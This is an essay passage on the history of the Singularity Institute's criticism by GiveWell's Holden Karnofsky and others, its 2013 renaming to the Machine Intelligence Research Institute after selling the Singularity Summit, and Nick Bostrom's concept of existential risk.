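Even people who liked the institute's subject often doubted the quality of its research. In November 2011, within hours of becoming executive director, Muehlhauser invited readers of LessWrong to ask him anything about the organization. He answered many of the questions that December in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. In a question that did not mention the institute's name, a user called quartz asked how he would address "the perceived and actual lack of rigor" associated with the institute. Quartz claimed that almost no academics believed it was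 doing high-quality research, and that most of its publications were high-level arguments that AI researchers could not use.

Carl Shulman, who worked for the institute, disputed part of this in the written discussion. Chalmers had called its work on decision theory (the study of how an agent should make decisions) a major advance, but was frustrated that nobody had presented it properly to academics in the field. Bostrom and others had said the institute helped their own research. Shulman conceded, however, that they were a minority, and that the institute had no staff with doctorates and was not well integrated with academia. He thought the main problems were recruitment and secrecy. Yudkowsky had spent several years writing for a general audience, partly to find future researchers, and was reluctant to publish anything that might help someone build a dangerous AI.

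In the same discussion, Muehlhauser replied that he had started from "pretty close to 0 on transparency" and was working on a new website, monthly progress reports and a published strategic plan. Apart from Chalmers's paper, his chapter for the Springer volume was the first to set out much of the institute's reasoning in mainstream academic form. He worried about explaining his strategy in public, because people without the background would penalize him "for sounding crazy". A new name would have done little to remove that worry, because it concerned what the institute believed.

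Donors raised similar doubts. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, had been asked several times for its opinion of the institute. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky first answered in June 2010, in a blog post about the Singularity Summit. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off serious discussion of them, but GiveWell did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell 2010). Karnofsky planned to attend the Summit anyway and encouraged others to go. The conference's name evidently didn't put him off, though he knew that other people laughed at the subject.

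Karnofsky interviewed members of the institute in February 2011. His notes, which the institute's staff corrected, show that it was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Two of its staff were trying to publish in academic journals, partly to improve the group's prestige. Karnofsky told the institute's members that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one would be enormously beneficial. But he saw no evidence that they were the people to build a Friendly AI, such as patents, commercially valuable inventions, or publications outside philosophy.

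The institute's representatives answered that patents and inventions might help others build a dangerous AI first. Karnofsky suggested harmless products instead, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would test their abilities and bring in money. He noted that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, such as Summit speakers, but few endorsed its mission. The representatives mentioned Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's arguments and had found nobody.

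Tallinn defended the institute when Karnofsky questioned him that May. In the exchange published by GiveWell (2011), he quoted Moshe Looks, the lead developer of general AI at Google, telling an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". At least one AI developer at a large company therefore took Yudkowsky seriously despite the institute's name and lack of credentials. Tallinn also thought the Summit was a valuable place to spread the ideas.

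### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer assessment on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He first argued against the institute's case for its work, then assessed the organization itself. He wrote that the institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence, a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It thought such a machine would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would reshape the world to get the highest score. The institute wanted a theory that would make the rule match what people want.

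His first objection was that a machine built on this theory would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal proof of safety and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The proof, the definition of safety or the machine's model of the world might contain an error, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He called this placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

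The second objection was that the institute ignored a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and reports the result, whereas an agent also carries the action out. He thought an extremely intelligent tool was possible and should be the default expectation, since nearly all existing software works that way. It could also help people solve the problem of Friendly AI. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that the machine must be an agent.

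Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario seemed to need a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought specialized programs might instead improve until they had changed the world so much that present theories of Friendliness were useless. He saw an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or nonsensical. He also remarked that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounded powerful but had not led to many "explosions" in software. This remark criticized Good's argument, the sense of "singularity" that the institute defended.

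His complaints about the organization, which a LessWrong user reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, were these:

- The institute had written an enormous amount without giving a clear answer to any of his three objections.
- It had few impressive endorsements, considering how much was at stake if it was right.
- It had passed up chances to test itself by aiming for achievements that outsiders could recognize.
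- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people.
- Its staff spent most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, and little on AI or on the theory of Friendliness.
- Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, about 22 percent of that year's budget of $541,080, and it had never explained the matter satisfactorily in public.

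Karnofsky did not list the name among his objections. He came closest to it when discussing the institute's endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at Summits he thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the institute because of the Summit or out of enthusiasm for ambitious technology. The word had attracted famous allies, as the founders had hoped in 2000, but their support did not persuade a sceptical donor who thought they had other reasons for giving it.

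Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted the reply in the institute's favour and had a good impression of its new leadership, but he still concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating. Many supporters argued that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, and Karnofsky (2016) remembered this as the main argument of most of the supporters he met. He rejected it, as did the institute's most prominent members.

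However, in the full post on LessWrong he called reducing existential risk a relatively promising field for philanthropy. He advised donors who cared about it to set their money aside until better organizations appeared, and suggested they could do so by creating a fund with "existential risk" in its name.

Karnofsky's silence about "singularity" is good evidence that the institute's problems went well beyond its name, since a critic who listed a theft and the staff's choice of blog posts would probably have mentioned bad branding too. It is much weaker evidence about people who knew less of the institute's work. Karnofsky had been reading and questioning the institute for two years, and he posted the critique only on LessWrong, whose readers already knew what the institute was. A computer scientist who stopped reading at the name would have left no critique, and Muehlhauser later described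 one researcher whom the name had put off.

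## How the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012 to 2013

The name put off an AI researcher who had never dealt with the institute. A possible supporter had found the institute's old website and wanted to know whether its mission was worth caring about. He sent the researcher its short summary, a 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, and asked if these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the paper, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, which the paper does not use in its argument.

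On 19 June 2012, the month after Karnofsky's critique, executive director Luke Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to suggest new names for the institute in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. In an earlier post, *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, the institute had asked readers to name an organization it planned to split off to teach good reasoning, and a reader had suggested the winning name, Center for Applied Rationality. The date of Muehlhauser's post comes from a list of links under the earlier one.

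### The June 2012 post

Muehlhauser wrote that "singularity" used to mean the intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence, or an event horizon, but that after Kurzweil's book succeeded, most people took it to mean accelerating change. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since Vinge had already combined several meanings in 1993. Muehlhauser asked how often the institute had missed the chance to meet capable people because they thought it was arguing for Kurzweil's curves. A friend in Britain had told him that he never used the word when talking about AI risk because the people he knew considered the accelerating-change version "a bit mental".

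He expected LessWrong's readers to share his fondness for the name, and he admitted that technical writers often used the word for the intelligence explosion. He thought neither was a strong reason to keep the word in the name of an organization for reducing AI risk. As a quick first attempt, he offered four alternatives: "A.I. Impacts Research", "The Center for AI Safety", "Beneficial Architectures Research" and "The I.J. Good Institute", the last in honour of the man who described the intelligence explosion.

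He added that the idea of changing the name was not originally his, and that the institute would almost certainly keep its name for at least another year. For the moment he only wanted to collect suggestions and do some market testing.

His story is second-hand evidence about one person, but it isolates the effect of the name unusually well. Unlike Karnofsky and the AAAI panel, who had objected to the institute's actual views, this researcher objected to a view it did not hold, with a document at hand that would have corrected the mistake.

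### Was one story enough?

Some readers doubted that the institute needed a new name. One asked whether there was any rigorous evidence for such an expensive and risky change, since Muehlhauser had offered only an anecdote. This reader also suspected that the researcher in the anecdote might have read the summary, or at least skimmed it. Its first paragraph described an AI that would "snowball" into a cascade of self-improvements, which can sound a lot like accelerating change to someone who has just seen the word "Singularity". If so, the institute needed a better summary more than a new name. The reader suggested two cheap changes. The summary could start with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI and leave the intelligence explosion until later, and the top of the website could carry a line such as "Pioneering safe-AI research".

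Someone else in the discussion said they would have written back to the researcher, agreed that Kurzweil's argument was poor and recommended a better one. The response was the best argument in the discussion for a new name. The institute could write back only because the supporter had told it what happened, and it would never hear from people who asked a knowledgeable friend, got the same answer and lost interest.

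That also explains why nobody could produce the rigorous evidence. People put off by a name seldom say so, which makes it hard to know how many there are. The institute could have measured the effect by showing AI researchers the same summary under different names. Muehlhauser's market testing might have done this, but he did not say what form it would take.

Another reader pointed out that a tagline explaining the different kinds of singularity can make matters worse with someone who already connects the word with Kurzweil, because it sounds like a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology and gives the listener no reason to look into it. The institute had already found that explaining did not always help. Yudkowsky had published a clear account of the three schools in 2007, and five years later an AI researcher still took "Singularity" to mean the curves.

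A few readers had stories or fears like Muehlhauser's. One had seen "a prestigious academic type" dismiss the institute out of hand because of its name. Another thought that, as a famous researcher or donor, they would hesitate to be linked with the idea "in its current degraded form", even if they supported the institute's work. This reader advised picking a name that donors and employees would be glad to mention to their families at dinner parties, and cared less about how well it described the work.

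A sceptical reader doubted that a longer look would have persuaded the academic, because many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity, and reading further might only waste such people's time. The AAAI panel's doubts about the intelligence explosion support this view. A new name could get a computer scientist to start reading, but persuading them depended on the arguments.

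### What the old name was worth

The old name evidently brought the institute some credit as well as some ridicule. Some readers defended it for the people it attracted. One wrote that anyone curious about accelerating change was likely to come across the institute, and that some of these people were clever, comfortable with strange ideas and used to thinking about the far future. Another, who was no admirer, said the name had once raised their opinion of the institute, because they had confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and assumed that Yudkowsky had written character-recognition software.

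One reader also worried that people who wanted AI sooner would stop donating to an organization named after AI's risks. Karnofsky had similarly wondered whether some of the institute's best-known backers shared its mission.

The reader who praised the name's attractions proposed a compromise. The institute could move most of its staff to a new organization concerned with AI risk and leave the Singularity Institute to run the Singularity Summit. Someone else liked the idea but pointed out that the Summit brought in a lot of the money. The tax figures support this. In 2011 the institute earned $282,134 from its programmes, about 30 percent of its revenue, and this income almost vanished once the Summit was gone. Six months after this exchange, the institute and the Summit did separate much as the reader had suggested, and the old name went with the Summit, though another organization paid for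 it.

### A respectable name as a disguise

The harshest critic in the discussion, whom some users wanted a moderator to deal with, thought the institute was a crank organization and that its name was a quick and useful warning. Without the word "Singularity", outsiders would have to spend time finding this out. The critic also objected to the order of events, arguing that an honest organization changes its goals first and then looks for a name to fit them. In the critic's view, an organization is swindling people if it loses a donor, studies how people reacted to its name and then searches for words that will bring in more money.

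The critic found the name "Center for AI Safety" especially misleading because an organization called that should work on things like self-driving cars, which the institute did not. The institute was concerned with a machine that might go from ordinary to vastly superhuman in a couple of weeks, which is about as extreme a singularity as anyone has described.

Another reader disliked the critic's tone but agreed that it looks suspicious when an organization switches to a more euphemistic name, especially since most people take "AI" to mean ordinary software. Someone replied that the institute wasn't trying to mislead anyone. They said "singularity" had become a sensational word tied to Kurzweil, and that a name closer to the institute's purpose of reducing the risk from a self-improving machine would inform people better.

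The critic had a point about accuracy, because the old name, in Good's sense of the word, fit what the institute feared. But it failed as a warning to the researcher in Muehlhauser's story, who learned nothing true about the institute from its name and rejected the institute for a view it did not hold. The complaint about the order of events was stronger in June 2012 than in the following January. By then the institute had spun off its rationality training, sold its conference and begun to put its money into mathematics, so the new name came with new activities.

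### What readers liked and disliked

Most of the comments were about the suggested names. "Center for AI Safety" was the favourite, but one reader found "safety" juvenile, and another thought of parents telling children to fasten their seat belts. A third asked who would want to join people worried about the safety of something that did not exist yet. "The I.J. Good Institute" sounded prestigious, but few people had heard of Good, and one reader would have guessed it was a charity or a religious body. "Beneficial Architectures Research" suggested earthquake safety or better buildings.

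Several people wanted to keep Yudkowsky's word "Friendly". Others objected that it was a technical term and that outsiders would imagine robots designed to befriend people. One reader preferred a general name such as "The Center for Reducing Existential Risk", arguing that outsiders would then assume the institute had compared many dangers before settling on AI. The reader added that people would trust GiveWell less if it were called GiveToMalariaCauses.

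Two remarks came close to what the institute eventually did. When someone suggested the acronym CRISIS, for Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software, a reader said it sounded like Hollywood and that "bland but respectable" would be better. The reader who had watched an academic dismiss the institute proposed "Center for Advanced AI Research". That reader wanted the name to suggest advanced technical research on AI, perhaps with a university behind it, and to leave out "safety" because that word also made people think of films.

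### The sale to Singularity University

The decision came sooner than Muehlhauser had predicted. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit and would acquire the Singularity Institute brand, including the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under "a new brand to be determined" and would help produce the Summit in some later years.

Singularity University first approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, and the deal closed a year later. The approach came before the naming post, so Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, probably knew of it when he wrote that a name change within a year was very unlikely. He didn't mention it in the post. The university may at first have wanted only the conference, or he may have doubted that the two sides would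 agree. The institute had also recently bought singularity.org, which would have been an odd purchase if it expected to drop the word within months. The agreement obliged the institute to make a change that it had previously only considered, with no date set.

The fullest account of the episode from a supporter is *The Singularity Wars*, which Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, posted on LessWrong on 14 February 2013. Fox thought two organizations with such similar names might have been expected to fight over them, and he was pleased that one had paid the other instead. "Coase rules!" he wrote. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining is easy, a right tends to end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it at the start. Singularity University, which was building its business on the word, valued it more than the institute, whose director had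 spent part of the summer asking how to get rid of it.

The sale also showed that the brand had value, as some readers had argued in June. In the January newsletter, Muehlhauser described the Summit as a key asset for the university "in the singularity brand space". He credited Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, with the nonprofit equivalent of a successful exit, in which founders sell their start-up.

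### Three explanations in eight weeks

Muehlhauser explained the change of name several times that winter, and the reasons grew fewer.

In the press release he gave two reasons for the change: the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and a new name would prevent confusion between the two organizations. He had been blunter in June, when he wrote that Kurzweil's sense had taken the word over. He also said the institute began as a way to "investigate the science and ethics" of self-improving AI. That makes its beginnings sound more cautious than they were, since its founders wanted to bring the Singularity about in 2000.

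In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Singularity Institute told supporters that it would change its name "(to reduce brand confusion)" as part of the agreement. Muehlhauser wrote his opening letter about the institute's shift to research instead, and said it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". For twelve years, he wrote, the institute had mostly been building a movement through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and the community was now large enough to supply researchers if the institute could afford to hire them.

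On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI said it had agreed to change its name to avoid brand confusion when Singularity University acquired the Summit, and gave no other reason. It did not mention Kurzweil's curves, the AI researcher or any loss of credibility. Its only other comment on the old name was that staff and supporters naturally had positive associations with it, so any new name would feel strange for a time. MIRI's *March Newsletter* left out even the brand confusion and mentioned the sale of the Summit only in a note about a colleague who had left. In the newsletter, Muehlhauser repeated the case for the new name almost word for word but did not explain why the institute had given up the old one.

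Tact probably explains some of this. Kurzweil was a co-founder and the chancellor of Singularity University, and the institute expected to keep producing the Summit with the university, so it would have been awkward to say publicly that serious people laughed at the brand it had just sold.

Brand confusion was a real problem. When one supporter doubted this in an online discussion of the announcement, several others disagreed. One had told a man that Singularity University had bought the Summit from the institute, and he then emailed to suggest that his product might interest the institute now that it had acquired the Summit. Another had a friend in the Bay Area who claimed to know many people at the institute but kept giving names the supporter didn't recognize. A third said that almost every journalist he or she spoke to had confused the institute with Singularity University.

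Someone else said that people in the pub who had heard the word responded, "ah, Kurzweil!" Muehlhauser had described the same reaction in June. It is hard to separate from confusion with Singularity University, because anyone who mistook the institute for the university was mistaking it for one of Kurzweil's own projects. In another LessWrong discussion, a reader reported that academics often could not tell the two apart and thought badly of the university, which charged $25,000 for two months. The official reason for the change, confusion with the university, therefore covered part of the unofficial one, and MIRI could give it without insulting anybody.

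### What the sale brought in

Neither side announced a price. The best public evidence is in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, where the American news organization ProPublica has collected figures from the institute's tax returns.

| Year | Total revenue | Programme revenue | Sales of assets (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $158,891 | $0 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $282,134 | $0 |
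| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $295,086 | $332,324 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,203 | $365,806 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $6,794 | −$129,329 |

The institute reported no sales of assets in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 for 2012, the year the deal closed, and $365,806 for 2013. The total of $698,130 is a plausible guess at what Singularity University paid, and a payment in two parts would fit the pattern. The guess could be too high or too low, because the tax summary does not show what the institute sold, and the same line covers any other asset, including investments. That line also shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, which the sale of the Summit cannot explain. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an independent accountant's review for both 2012 and 2013, and these reviews are the most likely places to find a breakdown.

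Programme revenue, the money a nonprofit earns from activities such as selling tickets, fell from $295,086 to $1,203 in the first year without a Summit. If the whole $698,130 came from the university, it equalled about two and a third years of programme revenue at the earlier level. This comparison understates the value of the deal because it leaves out the cost of running conferences. The institute's expenses fell from $1,314,099 to $702,093 in the same year, although part of that fall must come from the separation of the Center for Applied Rationality.

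Muehlhauser called the payment for the yearly event a sizable chunk of funding. Most of it went into a separate fund for hiring researchers for a "Friendly AI team", and the institute told donors that it still needed their gifts for its daily work. It began its winter fundraiser on the same day as the press release.

### Why "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" won

Eight weeks passed between the press release and the announcement. The institute must have settled on the name well before then, because on 30 January Muehlhauser said that "MIRI" had been sounding better and better for the past few weeks.

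MIRI expected supporters to complain that the new name did not describe its work in detail. According to its market research, this was "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an organization's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI argued that universities and independent institutes had learned this long ago, citing the Center for Intelligent Systems at Berkeley, the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It did not report how many researchers it had asked or which other names it had tested.

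The complaint about partisan names makes sense to someone considering a job. A mathematician who joins an "AI Risk Reduction Institute" has taken a side in a dispute before publishing anything, and has to defend the choice to colleagues who may think the risk imaginary. Joining a machine intelligence research institute only tells colleagues what the mathematician studies. The complaint ruled out most of the names that LessWrong's readers had liked in June, which announced a concern with safety, risk or ethics. Those readers already supported the institute, which now wanted to recruit people who did not. In the earlier discussion about the rationality organization, one participant had warned that LessWrong's users were not typical minds, and that asking them barely counted as a first test.

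Muehlhauser also said that the name was easy to spell and pronounce, and that it reflected the institute's turn toward technical research. That turn had already begun when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week at the institute's Berkeley office, starting on 11 November 2012, working on a problem in mathematical logic. A sentence such as "this sentence is false" cannot consistently be either true or false, and related paradoxes limit what a formal system can state about itself. These limits matter for an AI that rewrites its own code, because it would have to reason about its own reasoning. The four showed that a system that assigns probabilities to sentences can avoid many of these paradoxes and define truth well enough to reason about itself.

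In December the institute described the event to supporters as a "Friendly AI math workshop". By March, MIRI was calling it "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". The workshop's new title dropped "Friendly AI", just as the institute's new name had dropped "Singularity". The new title used terms familiar to logicians, and the AAAI panel had been most willing to support safety work described in ordinary technical language like this.

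The people who had run the institute's public outreach were also leaving. Amy Willey, who had organized the last three Summits, moved to Michigan and stopped working for the institute after the sale. Michael Anissimov, its media director, left in January 2013, and MIRI attributed his departure to the sale and to major changes in its communications strategy.

### The other word it dropped

Fox noticed that the new name also left out "artificial intelligence". He wrote that the term had "burned out" in the AI winter of the early 1990s, when funding and enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and had been taboo in the software industry ever since. At Unicorn, a software start-up where he had worked, people did not use the term even among themselves, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science and another had a master's degree in AI. He thought "machine intelligence" was rare enough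 to avoid this stigma, so the institute had got rid of "two taboo words at once".

This explanation came from Fox, not MIRI. Two of the five institutions that MIRI held up as models had "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" in their names, so its staff evidently did not think the term would embarrass a researcher. Fox was also describing companies selling software, and an academic laboratory could treat the term differently. In any case, the institute had already dropped "for Artificial Intelligence" from its everyday name, and restoring "intelligence" made its subject clearer than "Singularity Institute" had.

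Fox thought the name was "perhaps too broad", since it could have belonged to any AI research group, including one rushing to build intelligent machines. MIRI wanted to lower the chances of a bad intelligence explosion and raise the chances of a good one. He still considered the name accurate. The critic who had complained of a disguise in June would presumably have disagreed, and the new name is open to that charge in a way the old one was not. In its defence, MIRI stated its unchanged purpose in the announcement, which was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". In effect, it had adopted the tagline proposal but paired the tagline with a neutral name.

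### How supporters took it

Most of the supporters who commented on the announcement approved, though few were excited. One thought "Singularity" had sounded like pseudoscience and found the new name adequate, not especially inspiring, but certainly better than the old one. Another disliked the change but suspected that this was nostalgia. Someone suggested testing for nostalgia by imagining that the institute had always been MIRI and asking whether anyone would want to rename it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One supporter remarked that the old name had sounded futuristic and the new one sounded technical, but that the same people were doing the same things. When another said the change looked like an attempt to escape the old name's bad image, someone replied that the reason was the agreement with the university.

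When one reader searched for "MIRI", the first result was, by an awkward coincidence, an episode of *Star Trek* about a planet where a disease has killed all the adults. The surviving children believe they are safe from it, and the crew have to persuade them otherwise. Someone from the institute said nobody there had known the plot.

The sale of the Summit pleased people at least as much as the new name. A commenter on Fox's post had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to speakers who did not really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that it had stopped. By March the new website was at Intelligence.org because the institute could not get miri.org. The staff's old email addresses no longer worked.

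### Two misleading dates

The institute's newsletters are an unreliable guide to when it changed its name, because MIRI later put the new name into some of the old issues. In the *September 2012 Newsletter*, as it now stands on MIRI's website, Muehlhauser reports a busy August for the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the institute did not announce until 30 January 2013. In the same letter he thanks readers for their support "as we work toward a positive Singularity". A newsletter from July 2012 has "exciting times at MIRI" and the same hope. Whoever made the substitutions changed only the institute's name and left the word "Singularity" where Muehlhauser had used it for the event. The January 2013 newsletter also carries the new name now, although it went out before the fundraiser ended on 20 January. The December 2012 newsletter still has the old name, as does a copy on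 Google Groups.

The institute agreed in December 2012 to give up its name as a condition of selling the Summit, and took the new one on 30 January 2013. Later accounts describe the change differently. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates it to 2012, says the new name was meant to reflect work on AI rather than "broader technological futurism", and lists the sale of the Summit as a separate event. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, correctly dates the change to 2013 but mentions the new name alongside the move to technical research.

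## Existential risk: the vocabulary of Oxford and Cambridge, 2002 to 2024

Nick Bostrom was using the term "existential risk" before he founded FHI, so the institute never had to drop "singularity". In 2001 he posted a notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit. He wrote that he wanted a better view of "what I call 'existential risks'". The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), came out the following March, three years before FHI existed. According to Oxford's record of the article, he was then in Yale's philosophy department.

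Bostrom moved in the same circles as the founders of the Singularity Institute. In his 2002 paper, he thanked one of them, Brian Atkins, and referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. In the 1990s he had become a transhumanist, someone who hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes transhumanists as united by the expectation of rapid changes that could converge in the Singularity. Yet the word appears in the 2002 paper only in the titles of works he cites, such as Vinge's essay. He did not explain why he left it out, but he probably had little use for it, because he was asking how humanity could lose its future, and asteroids and engineered viruses are as relevant to that question as machines.

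### What the term covers

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car harms one person, who can recover, a fatal crash kills one person, and genocide destroys a people. A thinner ozone layer harms everyone, but humanity could survive it. He called a risk existential if it threatened everyone with an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

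This definition covers extinction as well as disasters that people might survive but that would permanently limit what they could do or become. In 2002 Bostrom distinguished four kinds of existential disaster, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends and by the title of a book on general relativity. *The concept of existential risk* (2011) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) present a revised scheme, whose classes only roughly match those from 2002.

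| Class in 2002 | What happens | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity" | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | A posthuman society arises that realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realization |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises and gradually loses nearly everything of value | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination |

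Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In 2013 he replaced it with "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He also specified that "humanity" meant intelligent life originating on Earth, whatever its species. People could therefore change themselves until biologists no longer counted them as human, and this need not be a catastrophe, though permanently preventing such changes might be. A rich world in which unconscious machines had replaced people might also be a catastrophe, because arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

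### The sum in the 2013 paper

Bostrom used the definition to argue that even tiny reductions in existential risk are worth a great deal. He started from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because killing everyone would prevent all the history that might have followed.

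To put a number on that history, Bostrom assumed that at least a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. He then imagined somebody lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The expected gain is a hundred million lives or, as Bostrom put it, a hundred times the value of a million lives. This sum is correct, but a second one in the same passage is wrong. It includes minds that could run on computers across the reachable universe, which brings the total to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gave this figure a 1 percent chance of being right and calculated the value of cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He put the result at a hundred billion times a billion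 lives, which is 10²⁰, but his own figures give 10³⁰. The error understates the gain, so it doesn't weaken his conclusion.

Much more depends on his moral assumptions. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. If we count only the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013, the same cut in risk saves about 70 lives in expectation. The rest of the hundred million are people who did not exist yet.

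The calculation also can't show whether a particular project lowers the risk. Nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the chance of something that has never happened, and a project that accidentally raised the risk by that much would mean a hundred million fewer expected lives. Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument from the Singularity Institute's supporters. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that reasoning about extremely small chances raises unresolved problems. He offered only as a rule of thumb his principle of "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

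### How it differs from "singularity"

Anyone who uses the word "singularity" has to explain whether the event would be good, whereas an existential risk is something to avoid. Bostrom allowed for odd exceptions, such as a catastrophe that prevents a worse one. Nobody would suppose that a centre for studying existential risk was in favour of it, but the Singularity Institute had constantly run into the misunderstanding that it favoured the singularity.

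Using the term "existential risk" also doesn't require predicting a date. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1 percent. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically gave 10 to 20 percent for this century, and stressed that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement. Someone who thinks a superintelligent machine will probably never exist can accept all of this and still want researchers to study the danger.

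In 2013 Bostrom gave a further reason not to be reassured when experts call a catastrophe extremely unlikely, which is that their analysis might be wrong. If A is the analysis and X the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of the disaster if it does. The chance that the analysis is mistaken and the disaster happens is then one in a hundred thousand, ten times the original estimate. By this reasoning, the AAAI panel's general scepticism in 2009 about an intelligence explosion was not enough to dismiss the danger, since the panel would have needed to be very confident and to have good grounds for its confidence. But the same reasoning applies to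 any disaster that somebody can describe, so it doesn't show that AI deserves more attention than the others.

"Existential risk" also puts AI next to dangers that people already take seriously. Bostrom's 2002 list of possible "bangs", or sudden extinction disasters, is ranked roughly by likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Engineered viruses, natural pandemics and asteroids come lower. Bostrom admitted that some readers would find it frivolous to list the simulation next to nuclear war. But the AI entry did not require readers to believe in a growth curve. In his example, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

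"Existential risk" describes an outcome but, unlike "singularity" in Good's sense, not how a machine could bring it about. Bostrom still needed a feedback loop to explain that, and in 2002 he described one in which a human mind copied onto a computer keeps redesigning itself to be more intelligent. Because the two terms mean different things, FHI could not have solved the Singularity Institute's problem just by offering it a replacement word.

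### Machine intelligence in Oxford, existential risk in Cambridge

FHI used a plainer term for the technology itself, "human-level machine intelligence." In January 2011 it polled participants at a conference it held on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported the answers of 35 people, about 41 percent of those asked. The poll defined the term as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. It asked by what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

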